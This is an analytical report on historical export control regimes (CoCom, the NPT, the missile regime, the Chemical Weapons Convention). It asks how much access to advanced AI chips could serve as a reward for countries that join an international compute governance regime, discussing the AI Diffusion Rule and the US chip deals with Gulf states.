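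Toshiba had at first turned the Soviets down but, according to Lind and Mastanduno, it reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment, also against the rules. The French government defended the sales by saying that the machines were only slightly above the limit and that CoCom "did not work very well" anyway. CoCom was supposed to assure each member that the others were restricting their sales too, and in this case it failed to do so.

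CoCom had no power to impose penalties, so Congress imposed its own in a 1988 trade law, which Marks (2023) describes in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, a commentary for the Jamestown Foundation. The law barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company from selling anything in the United States for three years, and excluded them and the whole Toshiba Corporation from US government contracts for the same period. It also allowed the attorney general to sue foreign violators for the cost of restoring American military preparedness. Marks cites an estimate that the Pentagon might have needed up to $8 billion for new equipment to track the quieter submarines.

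These penalties were easier to carry out than the Battle Act's because the United States could do without one company's machines far more easily than it could do without France or Britain in NATO. The affair also drew attention to how seriously each member took its commitments. In 1988, members set up a working group on common standards for licensing and enforcement. In 1990, they agreed to meet those standards in full by April 1991, four decades after CoCom was founded and less than a year before the Soviet Union dissolved.

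### Three lessons and a kinder reading

Lind and Mastanduno draw three pessimistic lessons from this history. Controls that start out narrow keep growing, which makes them harder to enforce and tempts suppliers to defect. The target obtains the technology anyway, and pressuring allies to comply damages the alliance.

American officials wanted longer control lists. In the late 1970s the Defense Department drew up a catalogue of critical technologies in 15 broad areas, and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington pressed its partners to restrict even ordinary personal computers. CoCom's own lists both grew and shrank. Members removed many goods in the mid-1950s and began another large cut in 1990, and Casey describes the expansions in between as infrequent. The lesson that control lists tend to grow therefore fits the United States better than CoCom, where any member could veto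 a new entry.

CoCom had a poor record of preventing leakage. By the early 1980s, the Soviet intelligence service had about 1,000 agents around the world collecting foreign technology. The Pentagon calculated that this effort had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10 to 12 years to 4 to 6 years in about a decade. But the size of the effort also suggests that the Soviet Union could not easily buy the technology openly. The historian Philip Hanson concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. Maurice Mountain, who had run the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years.

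Marks goes much further and suggests that export controls may have been as decisive as NATO in winning the Cold War. His evidence is that Russia after 1989 resembled America in the early 1950s. But central planning could have produced the same result. Soviet managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk new methods, and they often used Western technology poorly when they had it. Export controls could plausibly have delayed some military technologies by a few years, but the evidence does not support a larger claim.

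The worst quarrel came after Poland declared martial law in December 1981. The Reagan administration extended its sanctions to European firms that were supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Margaret Thatcher said that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend", and European governments told their firms to ignore the American ban and honour their contracts. But the administration had acted outside CoCom, and the founding members all stayed in the committee. Spain joined in 1985 and Australia in 1989. The quarrel mainly shows the danger of the strongest member bypassing a joint body.

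### What today's governments lack

Low trade with the target helped hold CoCom together, and it is the most important of the conditions that are missing today. Trade with the Warsaw Pact made up at most 10% of CoCom members' total trade, and the embargo affected only part of that. Stalin had himself limited this trade by keeping his bloc out of the Marshall Plan and largely out of Western markets. China, by contrast, is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Even in CoCom's time, dependence on the East worried governments. Truman noted in a letter that Italy bought an eighth of its imported coal from the Soviet bloc, and he used this to argue for leniency. China's hold on rare earths is much stronger, so countries now face a greater threat of retaliation as well as larger losses in sales.

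Allies also disagree more about the danger from China than CoCom's members did about the danger from the Soviet Union. Most of CoCom's members belonged to NATO, which existed to resist the Soviet Union, and Japan had its own alliance with the United States. Today Japan has a territorial dispute with China and has moved closer to Washington. South Korea and Taiwan worry about provoking Beijing, and the Netherlands faces no direct military threat from China.

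CoCom's secrecy would be hard to repeat because the United States publishes its Entity List and allied ministers have to defend their chip controls in public. The countries that make chips and chipmaking tools also don't depend on reconstruction aid that the United States could withhold.

Governments today also have no committee whose decisions take effect in every member country at once. Washington announced its chip controls before its partners had agreed to theirs, and Chinese firms used the gap to stockpile lithography machines. Marks argues for a new CoCom on these grounds. Lind and Mastanduno reject the idea because a formal body would force governments to choose between the United States and China, and some, perhaps including South Korea, would decline. They do think one condition is as favourable now as it was under CoCom, since the United States and its closest allies still control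 most of the technology in question.

CoCom's end suggests that its members' cooperation depended heavily on the Soviet threat. By the early 1990s, members had better licensing terms and stricter common standards than ever before. But after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many allies came to see the committee as an obstacle to bringing Russia into the world economy, and they closed it within three years.

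## What drew countries into the nuclear, missile and chemical control regimes?

CoCom never had more than 17 members, while the treaties against nuclear and chemical weapons each have about 190. Almost any government can join these treaties because they ban a kind of behaviour, such as building nuclear weapons, instead of targeting named countries. Casey dates this change of approach to the late 1960s, as concern about trade with the Soviet Union faded.

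Most countries probably joined for security reasons, or because membership placed little burden on them. Material benefits and trade penalties mattered to fewer countries, such as those with a chemical industry to protect or a space programme that needed foreign parts.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, the UN disarmament office, sets out the nuclear bargain. Governments began signing the treaty in 1968, and it took effect in 1970. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons. All other members promise never to acquire any, and Article III obliges them to accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounts that show whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out these checks on all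 the nuclear material in each of these countries.

In return, Article IV confirms every member's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article V also promises low-cost access to nuclear explosives for civilian projects such as digging canals, but governments soon lost interest and the article no longer has any practical effect.

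The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did little to reserve nuclear trade for members. Under Article III, an exporter may sell to a country outside the treaty as long as safeguards cover the material involved. In one respect, outsiders had easier terms than members, because they had to accept inspections only of their imports and could run a secret programme alongside. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but the group did not make safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities a condition of sale until 1992. The United States had required this of its customers since 1978.

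By 1992 most countries had already joined the treaty, and many of them had no nuclear industry that a trade ban could hurt, so security explains their membership better than the threat of a ban does. A country that gave up nuclear weapons could expect inspections of any neighbour that did the same, and many members had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. Most of the others had no realistic way to build a bomb, so they gave up little by joining. In the participation condition, either the security benefit (S) was high or what the country gave up (C) was small, so the membership benefits (M) did not need to be large.

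### What the nuclear benefits were worth

The most visible benefit is the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which helps countries use nuclear techniques in fields such as cancer treatment, crop breeding and power generation. Its main fund had a target of €96 million for 2024 and €98 million for 2025, according to the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Fund Allocation for 2025* (2024). Split evenly among the agency's 177 members, the 2024 target comes to about €540,000 each. The programme is open to all IAEA members, including India and Pakistan, which have not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

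Developing countries have long complained about how the agency pays for this programme. Members must contribute to the regular budget, which pays for inspections, but contributions to the cooperation fund are voluntary. According to the IAEA, 111 members paid their full share of the fund in 2024, 16 paid part of it and 50 paid nothing. The agency's accounts show that compulsory contributions brought in €423.3 million that year, more than four times the fund's target, while voluntary payments to the agency as a whole fell by 11.4%. But in June 2026 the agency had enough money to operate only until mid-August, and more than half of its members had not paid their regular contributions, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

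Some members also wanted technology that exporters would not sell. Plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium can make fuel for reactors or material for bombs, so exporters rarely supply them. Exporters set these limits in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where most developing countries have no vote.

Other critics think the sharing went too far. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues against the chemical weapons treaty in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. The paper blames Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s, for spreading reactors to Iran and North Korea. India's 1974 nuclear test gives this objection some support. If a regime rewards countries with the technology it controls, some of them may use it to do what the regime is meant to prevent.

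Disappointment with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has reduced goodwill among its members, but only North Korea has left, announcing its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty's review conferences ended in deadlock in 2015, 2022 and 2026, and *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) lists peaceful uses among the continuing disputes. But *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes each failure to a single regional issue, which in 2026 was Iran.

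In 1995, the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that had no nuclear weapons gave up their best chance to bargain by agreeing to extend the treaty indefinitely. Its initial term was 25 years, after which a majority of members could instead have renewed it for a fixed period and demanded more before renewing it again.

### Rockets and American sanctions

The G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987, and it now has 35 members. Its members restrict exports of missiles, rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, as well as the parts and know-how to build them. The regime is not a treaty, and its members may build such missiles themselves. Its controls affect civilian space programmes because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can usually carry a warhead too.

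The most concrete benefit of joining the missile regime came from a 1990 American law that imposes sanctions on foreign companies that trade in missile technology. These companies lose American government contracts and export licences, usually for two years, and in the worst cases they cannot sell to the United States at all. But if a government follows the regime's rules, the law exempts trade it has properly authorised and sales to buyers in its country. Selling to a space agency inside the regime was therefore less risky for foreign suppliers than selling to one outside it, although membership did not entitle a country to buy the technology.

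In 1992 the United States imposed these sanctions on the Russian space company Glavkosmos and India's space agency over a sale of rocket engines and the technology to make them. The following year Russia agreed to withhold the technology and follow the regime's rules. The United States then let Russian rockets compete to launch commercial satellites, within a quota, and brought Russia into the International Space Station. Russia joined the regime in 1995. The timing suggests that the space business mattered a great deal to Russia, whose space industry badly needed foreign income.

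From 1993, American policy was to support most new members of the missile regime only if they gave up long-range military missiles. South Africa had been developing a satellite launcher closely related to an Israeli ballistic missile, and in 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on its state arms company, Armscor. South Africa cancelled the launcher in 1993 and joined the regime in 1995. The sanctions were probably only part of the reason, because apartheid was ending and the launcher had few likely customers.

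Brazil also joined in 1995. It had stopped work on long-range military missiles but kept its satellite launcher, which foreign export controls had delayed. Membership did little to help the launcher. American officials remained reluctant to support it, an explosion on the launch pad killed 21 people in 2003, and Brazil eventually cancelled the project without having reached orbit.

South Korea, by contrast, was attracted by the prospect of more military freedom through relief from an older and stricter American restriction. Since 1979 it had limited its missiles to a range of 180 kilometres under an understanding with Washington. In January 2001 the two governments raised the limit to 300 kilometres, and South Korea joined the regime two months later. It then worked with Russia on a space launcher that reached orbit in 2013.

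### A trade ban with a deadline

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect on 29 April 1997, penalises outsiders more directly. Its members must destroy any chemical weapons they have and open civilian chemical plants to inspection. In return, according to the American non-profit NTI, they get access to chemicals and technology for peaceful use, and help if someone attacks them with chemical weapons.

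Whether a country outside the Chemical Weapons Convention can buy a chemical depends on which of three lists, called schedules, the chemical is on. Rautenbach and Kumar, two staff members of the organisation that runs the convention, explain the rules in their chapter *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

| List | Example | Sales to non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | None since April 1997 |
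| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, for dyeing textiles | None since 29 April 2000 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, for making plastics | Allowed with an end-use certificate |

The buyer's government has to name the end users in the certificate and promise that nobody will resell the chemicals or use them for weapons. For the first three years, members could also sell Schedule 2 chemicals to outsiders on similar terms, which gave other governments time to join before the ban on those sales began. The ban does not cover products with only small amounts of these chemicals, or consumer goods packaged for retail sale.

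Rautenbach and Kumar write that the trade measures promoted universal membership, but they give no figures. Zanders and French (1999) give more detailed evidence in *Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, which compares regions. Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia traded in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals and were far from the centre of the Arab-Israeli conflict. By ratifying, they protected their industries from the coming ban. South Africa had similar trade interests, and Kenya and Cameroon, which also ratified, had linked the convention to their economic development.

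Trade made no difference where governments thought they needed chemical weapons to survive. Egypt and several other Arab states refused to sign the Chemical Weapons Convention unless Israel joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel signed the convention in 1993 but announced it would not ratify it. Zanders and French thought the cost of carrying out the convention could easily exceed the gains for poor countries that faced no chemical weapons threat and had little chemical trade, such as Angola and Mozambique.

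If the April 2000 deadline had caused a rush, ratifications should have sped up before it. The table combines counts from Zanders and French, the Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2000), its *Chemical Weapons Convention Signatories and States-Parties* (2001) and Spence's *Achieving Effective Action on Universality and National Implementation* (2005).

| Date | Members | New members per month since the previous count |
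|---|---|---|
| 29 April 1997 | 87 | |
| May 1998 | 107 | 1.6 |
| April 2000 | 131 | 1.0 |
| April 2001 | 143 | 1.0 |
| End of 2002 | 147 | 0.2 |
| February 2004 | 159 | 0.9 |

About one country a month joined in the two years before the ban and in the year after it. The membership counts are too far apart in time to rule out a surge in the final weeks before the ban, and governments had known about it since 1993, so some may have joined early because of it. But countries nearly stopped joining in 2001 and 2002, when the ban was fully in force.

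Spence reports that in those two years the convention's organisation lacked stable funding for its outreach to governments. Its staff found that countries stayed out mostly for administrative reasons. Small countries did not have the money or officials to draft the necessary laws, and several African governments had more urgent problems, such as AIDS, drought and debt. In October 2003 members adopted a plan to help with legislation and send advisers. Twelve countries joined between the end of 2002 and February 2004, though Libya joined as part of a wider deal with the United States and Britain to give up its weapons programmes. The convention now has 193 members.

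The trade ban may have had its largest effect in the United States, whose own chemical companies would have lost business if the Senate had refused to ratify. Their trade association estimated that $600 million a year in sales was at risk, according to *Industry strongly supports CWC*, which the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention produced as part of the Clinton administration's campaign for ratification. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed (Congressional Research Service, 2002), five days before the convention took effect. The companies also supported the convention because they wanted to repair a public image damaged by their production of Agent Orange for the Vietnam War.

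Chemical exporters, like nuclear ones, weakened the reward for joining a treaty. Western governments formed the Australia Group in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons made largely with supplies from Western companies. The group kept its own export controls after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. These covered some chemicals not in the convention's schedules and in principle applied to countries whether or not they had joined the convention. Developing countries objected that they had accepted inspections in return for trade and still faced the old restrictions.

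### India's benefits without full membership

India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a 1992 rule of the Nuclear Suppliers Group cut it off from most foreign reactors and fuel. By 2008 its power reactors were running at about half their capacity, largely because it was short of uranium. That September, after three years of American lobbying, the group exempted India from the rule. In return, India, which kept its nuclear weapons, promised to put its civilian reactors under safeguards, continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests and bring its export controls into line with those of the nuclear and missile regimes.

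India soon signed contracts for foreign uranium. American companies gained less than they had hoped, partly because a 2010 Indian law made reactor suppliers liable for accidents. India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in June 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018. Later in 2018 the United States made India eligible for a licence exception that covers many sensitive goods and had mostly been open to members of all four regimes. China has blocked India's entry to the fourth, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, arguing that new members should belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

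India adopted the export rules of four regimes and joined three of them, which supporters of the waiver can cite in its favour. But India already had a good record of not selling nuclear technology, so the waiver may have changed its behaviour only a little. The United States and its partners also granted their strongest inducement at the start, so after 2008 they had much less to offer in exchange for a binding test ban or limits on India's production of bomb material.

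India's exception annoyed countries that had given up nuclear weapons to get the same trade. Pakistan asked for its own waiver and did not get one, but China agreed to build it more reactors anyway, claiming an older agreement allowed the sale. Few other countries could have obtained India's terms, which it got because it was a huge market and Washington wanted it as a partner against China.

### What carries over to chips

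The Chemical Weapons Convention bans sales to non-members only where members had little civilian business to lose. Plastics makers use large quantities of phosgene, so non-members may still buy it with an end-use certificate. AI chips are more like phosgene than the nerve agent sarin, because hospitals, banks and film studios can use the same chips as weapons designers. A ban on selling AI chips to non-members would therefore be more credible if it covered only the newest chips or the largest orders and required end-use certificates for the rest. Even a limited ban could strongly encourage countries to join, since computing power is worth far more to most economies than a textile-dyeing chemical.

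Industry could also support a ban of this kind, as it did in the American chemical debate. Cloud companies in a country considering membership would lobby their government to join if staying out meant losing their chip supply. Chipmakers with large sales to China would still have reason to lobby against the ban.

Nuclear safeguards would be harder to copy. Inspectors measure nuclear material, and if some is missing they have reason to suspect diversion. A customer can misuse a chip without removing it from the data centre, so counting chips would reveal smuggling but not what the customer was training.

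A regime aimed at China would also lack the main attraction of the nuclear and chemical treaties, which is that a country's neighbours accept the same limits. A Southeast Asian government that policed re-exports to China would get no assurance about anyone else's AI systems. A worldwide limit on large training runs would be more like the older treaties because it would bind everyone. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a limit and draws on the nuclear and chemical regimes for its design.

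The missile regime's sanctions exemption is probably the easiest feature to adapt. The United States could accept a member government's licence for a chip sale in place of its own, and keep its full controls on everyone else. This would take few resources and would not require sharing new technology. But it would depend on American law, which Congress or a later president could change.

The chemical convention began gaining members again once its staff had the money to help countries write laws and train officials, which cost far less than providing reactors or rocket technology. Many importing countries would need the same kind of help if they had to license re-exports and inspect data centres.

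## How much is access to AI chips worth as a reward for joining?

Most proposals for an AI compute regime reward members by letting them buy advanced chips freely and denying outsiders the same right. This reward costs supplier governments almost nothing, because their firms still sell the chips at full price. Members can also withhold it from outsiders, as Nordhaus's clubs require.

A country gains only if membership gets it chips that it could not otherwise have. Suppose it would buy N chips as a member and could get n as an outsider, whether by placing small orders, renting computers abroad or buying from another maker. If each chip is worth v more to its users than it costs, the membership benefit is roughly

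M = v × (N − n)

Buyers in most countries currently need no individual licence for AI chips, so joining would add almost nothing to those countries' access. Suppliers could make access a reward only by first cutting outsiders off, and a government that loses access it already had will probably see that as a threat.

### A Non-Proliferation Treaty for chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that broke the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. The agency would help write the safeguards and check whether each country followed them. A country that failed could regain access by complying later.

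To qualify, a government would have to track the advanced chips on its territory and regulate the companies that train the largest models. The companies would have to assess the risks of a training run before starting it, protect their models from theft, report how they use their data centres and share the results of safety tests. The agency would rely on reports and remote monitoring at first. Belfield treats inspections as a distant goal and notes that the IAEA took 13 years from its founding to agree standard terms for them.

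Members would cut off chips to countries outside the agreement only as the last step, so the founding members would do years of work before the agreement put any pressure on outsiders. They would first set up a registry of chips, which could start with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. They would then audit sellers and require security features on the chips, such as a way to verify a chip's location.

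Belfield wants the agreement to cover very few goods. He and his co-authors estimated that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. But these chips bring in a great deal of money. Nvidia's data centre business accounted for about 93% of its revenue in the quarter it reported in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*.

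One objection Belfield considers is that cutting countries off might encourage smuggling and home-grown chips. He replies that existing controls already encourage both, that smuggling is small, and that self-sufficiency is years if not decades away. The claim about smuggling now looks outdated, since Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, described it as large-scale the following spring.

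Another objection is that the agreement would divide the world unfairly, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did, and that big importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia would resent it. Belfield doesn't answer this directly, but says American chip controls already affect the whole world and will probably last. A further objection is that the agreement would antagonise China. Belfield replies that it would at least give China a way to regain access to chips, which the 2024 controls did not. But he thinks the agency would most likely consist of American allies, without China, which would make that offer largely theoretical.

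### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) adds market access to the reward. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to uncertified countries. One model for this is the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that names countries with weak rules against money laundering. Banks in those countries then face extra checks abroad.

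Unlike a chip ban, an import ban could put pressure on a country that makes its own chips. It would work much like Nordhaus's tariff on outsiders and could start with a few large economies. But it would be difficult to apply, because a customs officer cannot tell whether a company used an uncertified AI system to design a shoe or plan its delivery. As more companies use AI, the ban would also come to cover nearly all trade unless members defined it narrowly.

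Both schemes reward countries for regulating AI developers, and neither requires a target country. A regime aimed at China could offer the same reward for meeting different conditions, such as controlling re-exports.

### Three groups of countries

The AI Diffusion Rule is the closest any government has come to these schemes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued it in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule extended licence requirements for advanced AI chips to the whole world, but relaxed them to different degrees for different groups of countries.

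Companies from 18 favoured countries could generally buy chips for use there without a licence. The countries were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Buyers had to certify that they would not resell the chips outside the group or rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models. The 18 governments did not have to sign anything, because the bureau had picked countries it thought already guarded against diversion.

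China and other countries under an American arms embargo remained almost entirely shut out. The rest of the world fell in between, and buyers there could get chips in several ways. The table converts the bureau's limits into Nvidia H100s and prices them at about $25,000 each, the figure implied by CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*.

| Route | Limit in H100s | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 1,700 | $43 million |
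| National cap, total for 2025–2027 | 50,000 | $1.25 billion |
| National cap after a government agreement | 100,000 | $2.5 billion |
| Approved local company, by 2027 | 320,000 | $8 billion |

Small orders and the purchases of approved companies did not count towards the national cap. Approved cloud companies from the favoured countries could also build data centres in middle-group countries, but could place no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one of them. The bureau set the limits for approved local companies so that their largest clusters would stay about a year behind what the most advanced models required.

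The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explained that, to double its cap, a government had to align its export control, clean energy and technology security policies with those of the United States. This was the only part of the rule that rewarded a government for something like joining a regime, and the reward was modest. Doubling the cap gave a country another 50,000 chips, while a single approved company could buy more than six times as many, and a country could have several such companies. However, the bureau encouraged these companies to get an assurance from their government before applying, so a government's cooperation may have been worth more than the cap suggests.

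Signing an agreement also didn't open a path into the favoured group. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy considered this a mistake and recommended telling governments that a good enough offer could get them into that group. They also criticised the uniform cap, which India would have reached quickly. The cap allowed one chip for roughly every 11 people in Malta and one for every 29,000 in India.

The same rule was a reward for some countries and a penalty for others. In parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, companies had needed a licence for any purchase since 2023, so the new routes made buying easier. Poland had faced no restrictions before and now had a cap.

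### What the cap meant for Poland

When the rule came out, Poland was using less than 10% of its new limit, according to a deputy minister quoted in Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025). That is fewer than 5,000 H100s, or about $125 million worth. The government had announced an AI fund of 4.5 billion zloty (about $1.1 billion) for 2025, though most of it was EU money that Poland would have spent anyway. The whole fund could have bought about 44,000 chips, still within the limit.

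Suppose Poland had 5,000 chips in January 2025 and its demand doubled every year. It would want 40,000 by the end of 2027, which is below the cap of 50,000, so a higher cap would be worth nothing to it. If demand tripled every year instead, Poland would want 135,000 chips, 85,000 more than the cap allowed. An agreement with Washington would let it buy 50,000 of those 85,000. If each chip were worth $5,000 more to its users than it cost (an invented figure), the agreement would be worth $250 million, a fifth of what Poland would pay for the additional chips.

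Even that estimate could be too high. A single approved Polish company could have bought all 85,000 missing chips outside the cap, and Polish firms could have rented American or German machines over the internet for anything short of training a leading model. On the other hand, the cap was set in terms of processing performance, so its 50,000 H100s equaled only about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300s, and it would have amounted to a shrinking share of what other countries were building.

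The cap would have hurt Malaysia much more than Poland. CSIS cites a forecast that Malaysian data centres would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with nearly half of that capacity suited to the newest Nvidia chips. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, so the chips allowed under the national cap would have used about 70 megawatts, or about 4% of the suitable capacity. American cloud companies and approved local ones could have added chips beyond the cap, but Malaysia would still have had far more to gain than Poland from raising it.

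### Complaints from Europe

The rule left out 17 of the EU's 27 members. These were Austria, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal and every country that has joined since 2004. In a joint statement on the day of the announcement, EU commissioners Virkkunen and Šefčovič called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Members of the European Parliament complained that the rule split the single market into tiers and undermined a common European approach to AI, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025).

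Polish politicians were offended as well as worried about supply. President Andrzej Duda said the United States had not counted Poland among its closest and most trusted allies, and that this would harm Poland. The computer scientist Piotr Sankowski concluded that countries in the middle group "should forget about developing their own superintelligence". The deputy minister expected a problem for Polish AI only in the long term, with no effect in 2025 or 2026.

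The reaction was out of proportion to the number of chips Poland stood to lose in the near term, which suggests that much of the resentment came from the ranking itself. Poland and the Baltic states had strongly supported American security policy after Russia invaded Ukraine, but Washington gave them the same cap as Yemen. A regime that ranked countries by published criteria and gave them a way to move up might cause less resentment, although some governments would still object to the criteria.

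On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The rule shows how governments reacted to the offer, but it did not last long enough to show how many would have signed an agreement to get more chips.

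### What the Gulf states gave for chips

The administration then negotiated with countries one by one. In November 2025 it approved exports equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to two companies in Saudi Arabia and the UAE, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), a Chinese analysis critical of American policy. By CSIS's conversion, 35,000 Blackwells equal between 80,000 and 133,000 H100s, depending on the chip model. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed a whole country the equivalent of 50,000 H100s by default.

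The UAE accepted American security conditions, including the removal of Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. The UAE expects to earn a return on this investment, so it is not a payment for chips. But removing working equipment is a real cost, and it distanced the country from a Chinese supplier.

In July 2026 the United States gave the UAE something close to the favoured status of the Diffusion Rule. It moved the UAE into a group of countries that can use more licence exceptions, and let the UAE government and approved companies buy advanced chips without a licence. Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Reuters, 2026) lists the Emirati firms G42 and Core42 among those companies, along with Amazon, Apple and xAI. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026)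 notes that companies are approved individually, so being in the UAE is not enough to gain access.

The American government justified the upgrade partly by citing the UAE's commitments to protect sensitive technology. It also cited decades of cooperation against Iran, help during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February 2026, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Few other countries could offer as much. As with India's nuclear waiver, the terms reflected the UAE's strategic value as well as its export rules.

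The Gulf deals are still the best evidence that access to chips can persuade countries to cooperate. The Gulf states had the money and energy for very large data centres but needed American licences to buy the chips to fill them, so they stood to gain a lot from access. It is harder to say how much of the UAE's cooperation was due to the chips, because the UAE also wanted closer military ties with the United States.

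Other countries might now wait for a private deal instead of accepting a regime's standard terms. Washington also has few officials to negotiate such deals. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out that the Biden administration took months to help broker one agreement between Microsoft and G42 and never reached a broader one with the UAE government. They warn that dozens of such talks at once would produce either lopsided bargains or a backlog that unintentionally stopped exports.

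### A draft rule and an export programme

In early March 2026 the press reported that the Bureau of Industry and Security was drafting a new worldwide licensing rule. It would have sorted purchases by size:

- Buyers of fewer than 1,000 GB300s would have faced the lightest review.
- Larger projects would have needed American approval before applying for a licence. Fudan University expected this to involve disclosing customers and admitting American inspectors.
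- For more than 200,000 GB300s going to a single company, the host government would have had to give security assurances, and the buyer to make "matching investment" in American AI.

The draft had no favoured group, so it would have treated an ally's very large project like anyone else's. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, said the rule could help prevent diversion but called the requirements "overly broad". He worried that the administration meant to use them as leverage over allies rather than for security. A White House official said the draft did not reflect the president's policy, and the administration withdrew it on 13 March, eight days after the first reports.

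Three days later the Commerce Department opened a new phase of the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump had ordered in July 2025. The department invited groups of American companies to propose complete packages of chips, data storage, models, security measures and applications for sale abroad. Some groups would offer a full package at all times, while others would form for a particular deal. The commerce secretary selects the groups in consultation with other departments. Companies had 90 days from 1 April to submit proposals.

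For a country with few engineers, a ready-made package backed by the US government could be worth more than permission to buy chips, though the country would come to depend on American technology for its hardware and everything that runs on it. But the programme selects sellers and does not admit governments as members, so it mainly rewards countries for buying American products. To turn it into a membership benefit, the United States would have to reserve the packages, or the best terms on them, for countries that adopt matching export controls.

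### When access is worth a lot

As of December 2026, the value of chip access as a reward for joining varies greatly between countries. It is close to nothing for the supplier countries whose cooperation matters most, because their companies already buy chips without licences. Restricting their access in order to offer it back as a reward would be risky, because Japan and the Netherlands could respond by loosening their own controls on chipmaking tools.

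Licence-free access is worth most to Malaysia and the four other countries that the American rule of November 2026 singled out. A regime could offer their companies the exemption that American companies there already have, so a Malaysian data centre company could compete with Amazon on equal terms. The United States could make this offer without restricting anyone else.

How a regime treats China limits how badly it can treat other countries that stay out. Since January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has let licensing officers consider sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, if the buyer and seller meet conditions on military use, volume and testing. A regime could hardly refuse Indonesia the H200 for not joining while the United States, its leading member, sold the same chip to China,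 the target of the controls. Unless the United States reversed this policy, the regime could reserve only newer chips or easier licensing for its members.

Access is also worth more when chips are scarce. When factories cannot meet demand, a buyer who loses a place in the queue may wait a long time, so a regime could offer members earlier delivery as well as permission to buy. Excluding outsiders would also lose Nvidia few sales, because it could sell the same chips to someone else. But American companies would want the chips that go to members. The GAIN AI Act, a bill backed by some members of Congress, would make chipmakers meet American demand before exporting their best chips. If it became law, the United States would have the fewest chips to offer members during a shortage, when they would value access most.

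TradeArabia's *Nvidia rules out Jensen Huang comeback as quarterly revenue more than doubles* (2026) reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue reached $115.8 billion in the results it published in November 2026, double that of a year earlier, and that the company forecast further strong growth. At that rate, its data centre business takes in about $1.2 billion a day, nearly the cost of the 50,000 H100s that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country over three years. Nvidia could therefore lose most small importing countries as customers without much harm, so a threat to exclude them is believable. The revenue figures do not show whether chips are still scarce, because revenue also rises when chip prices rise.

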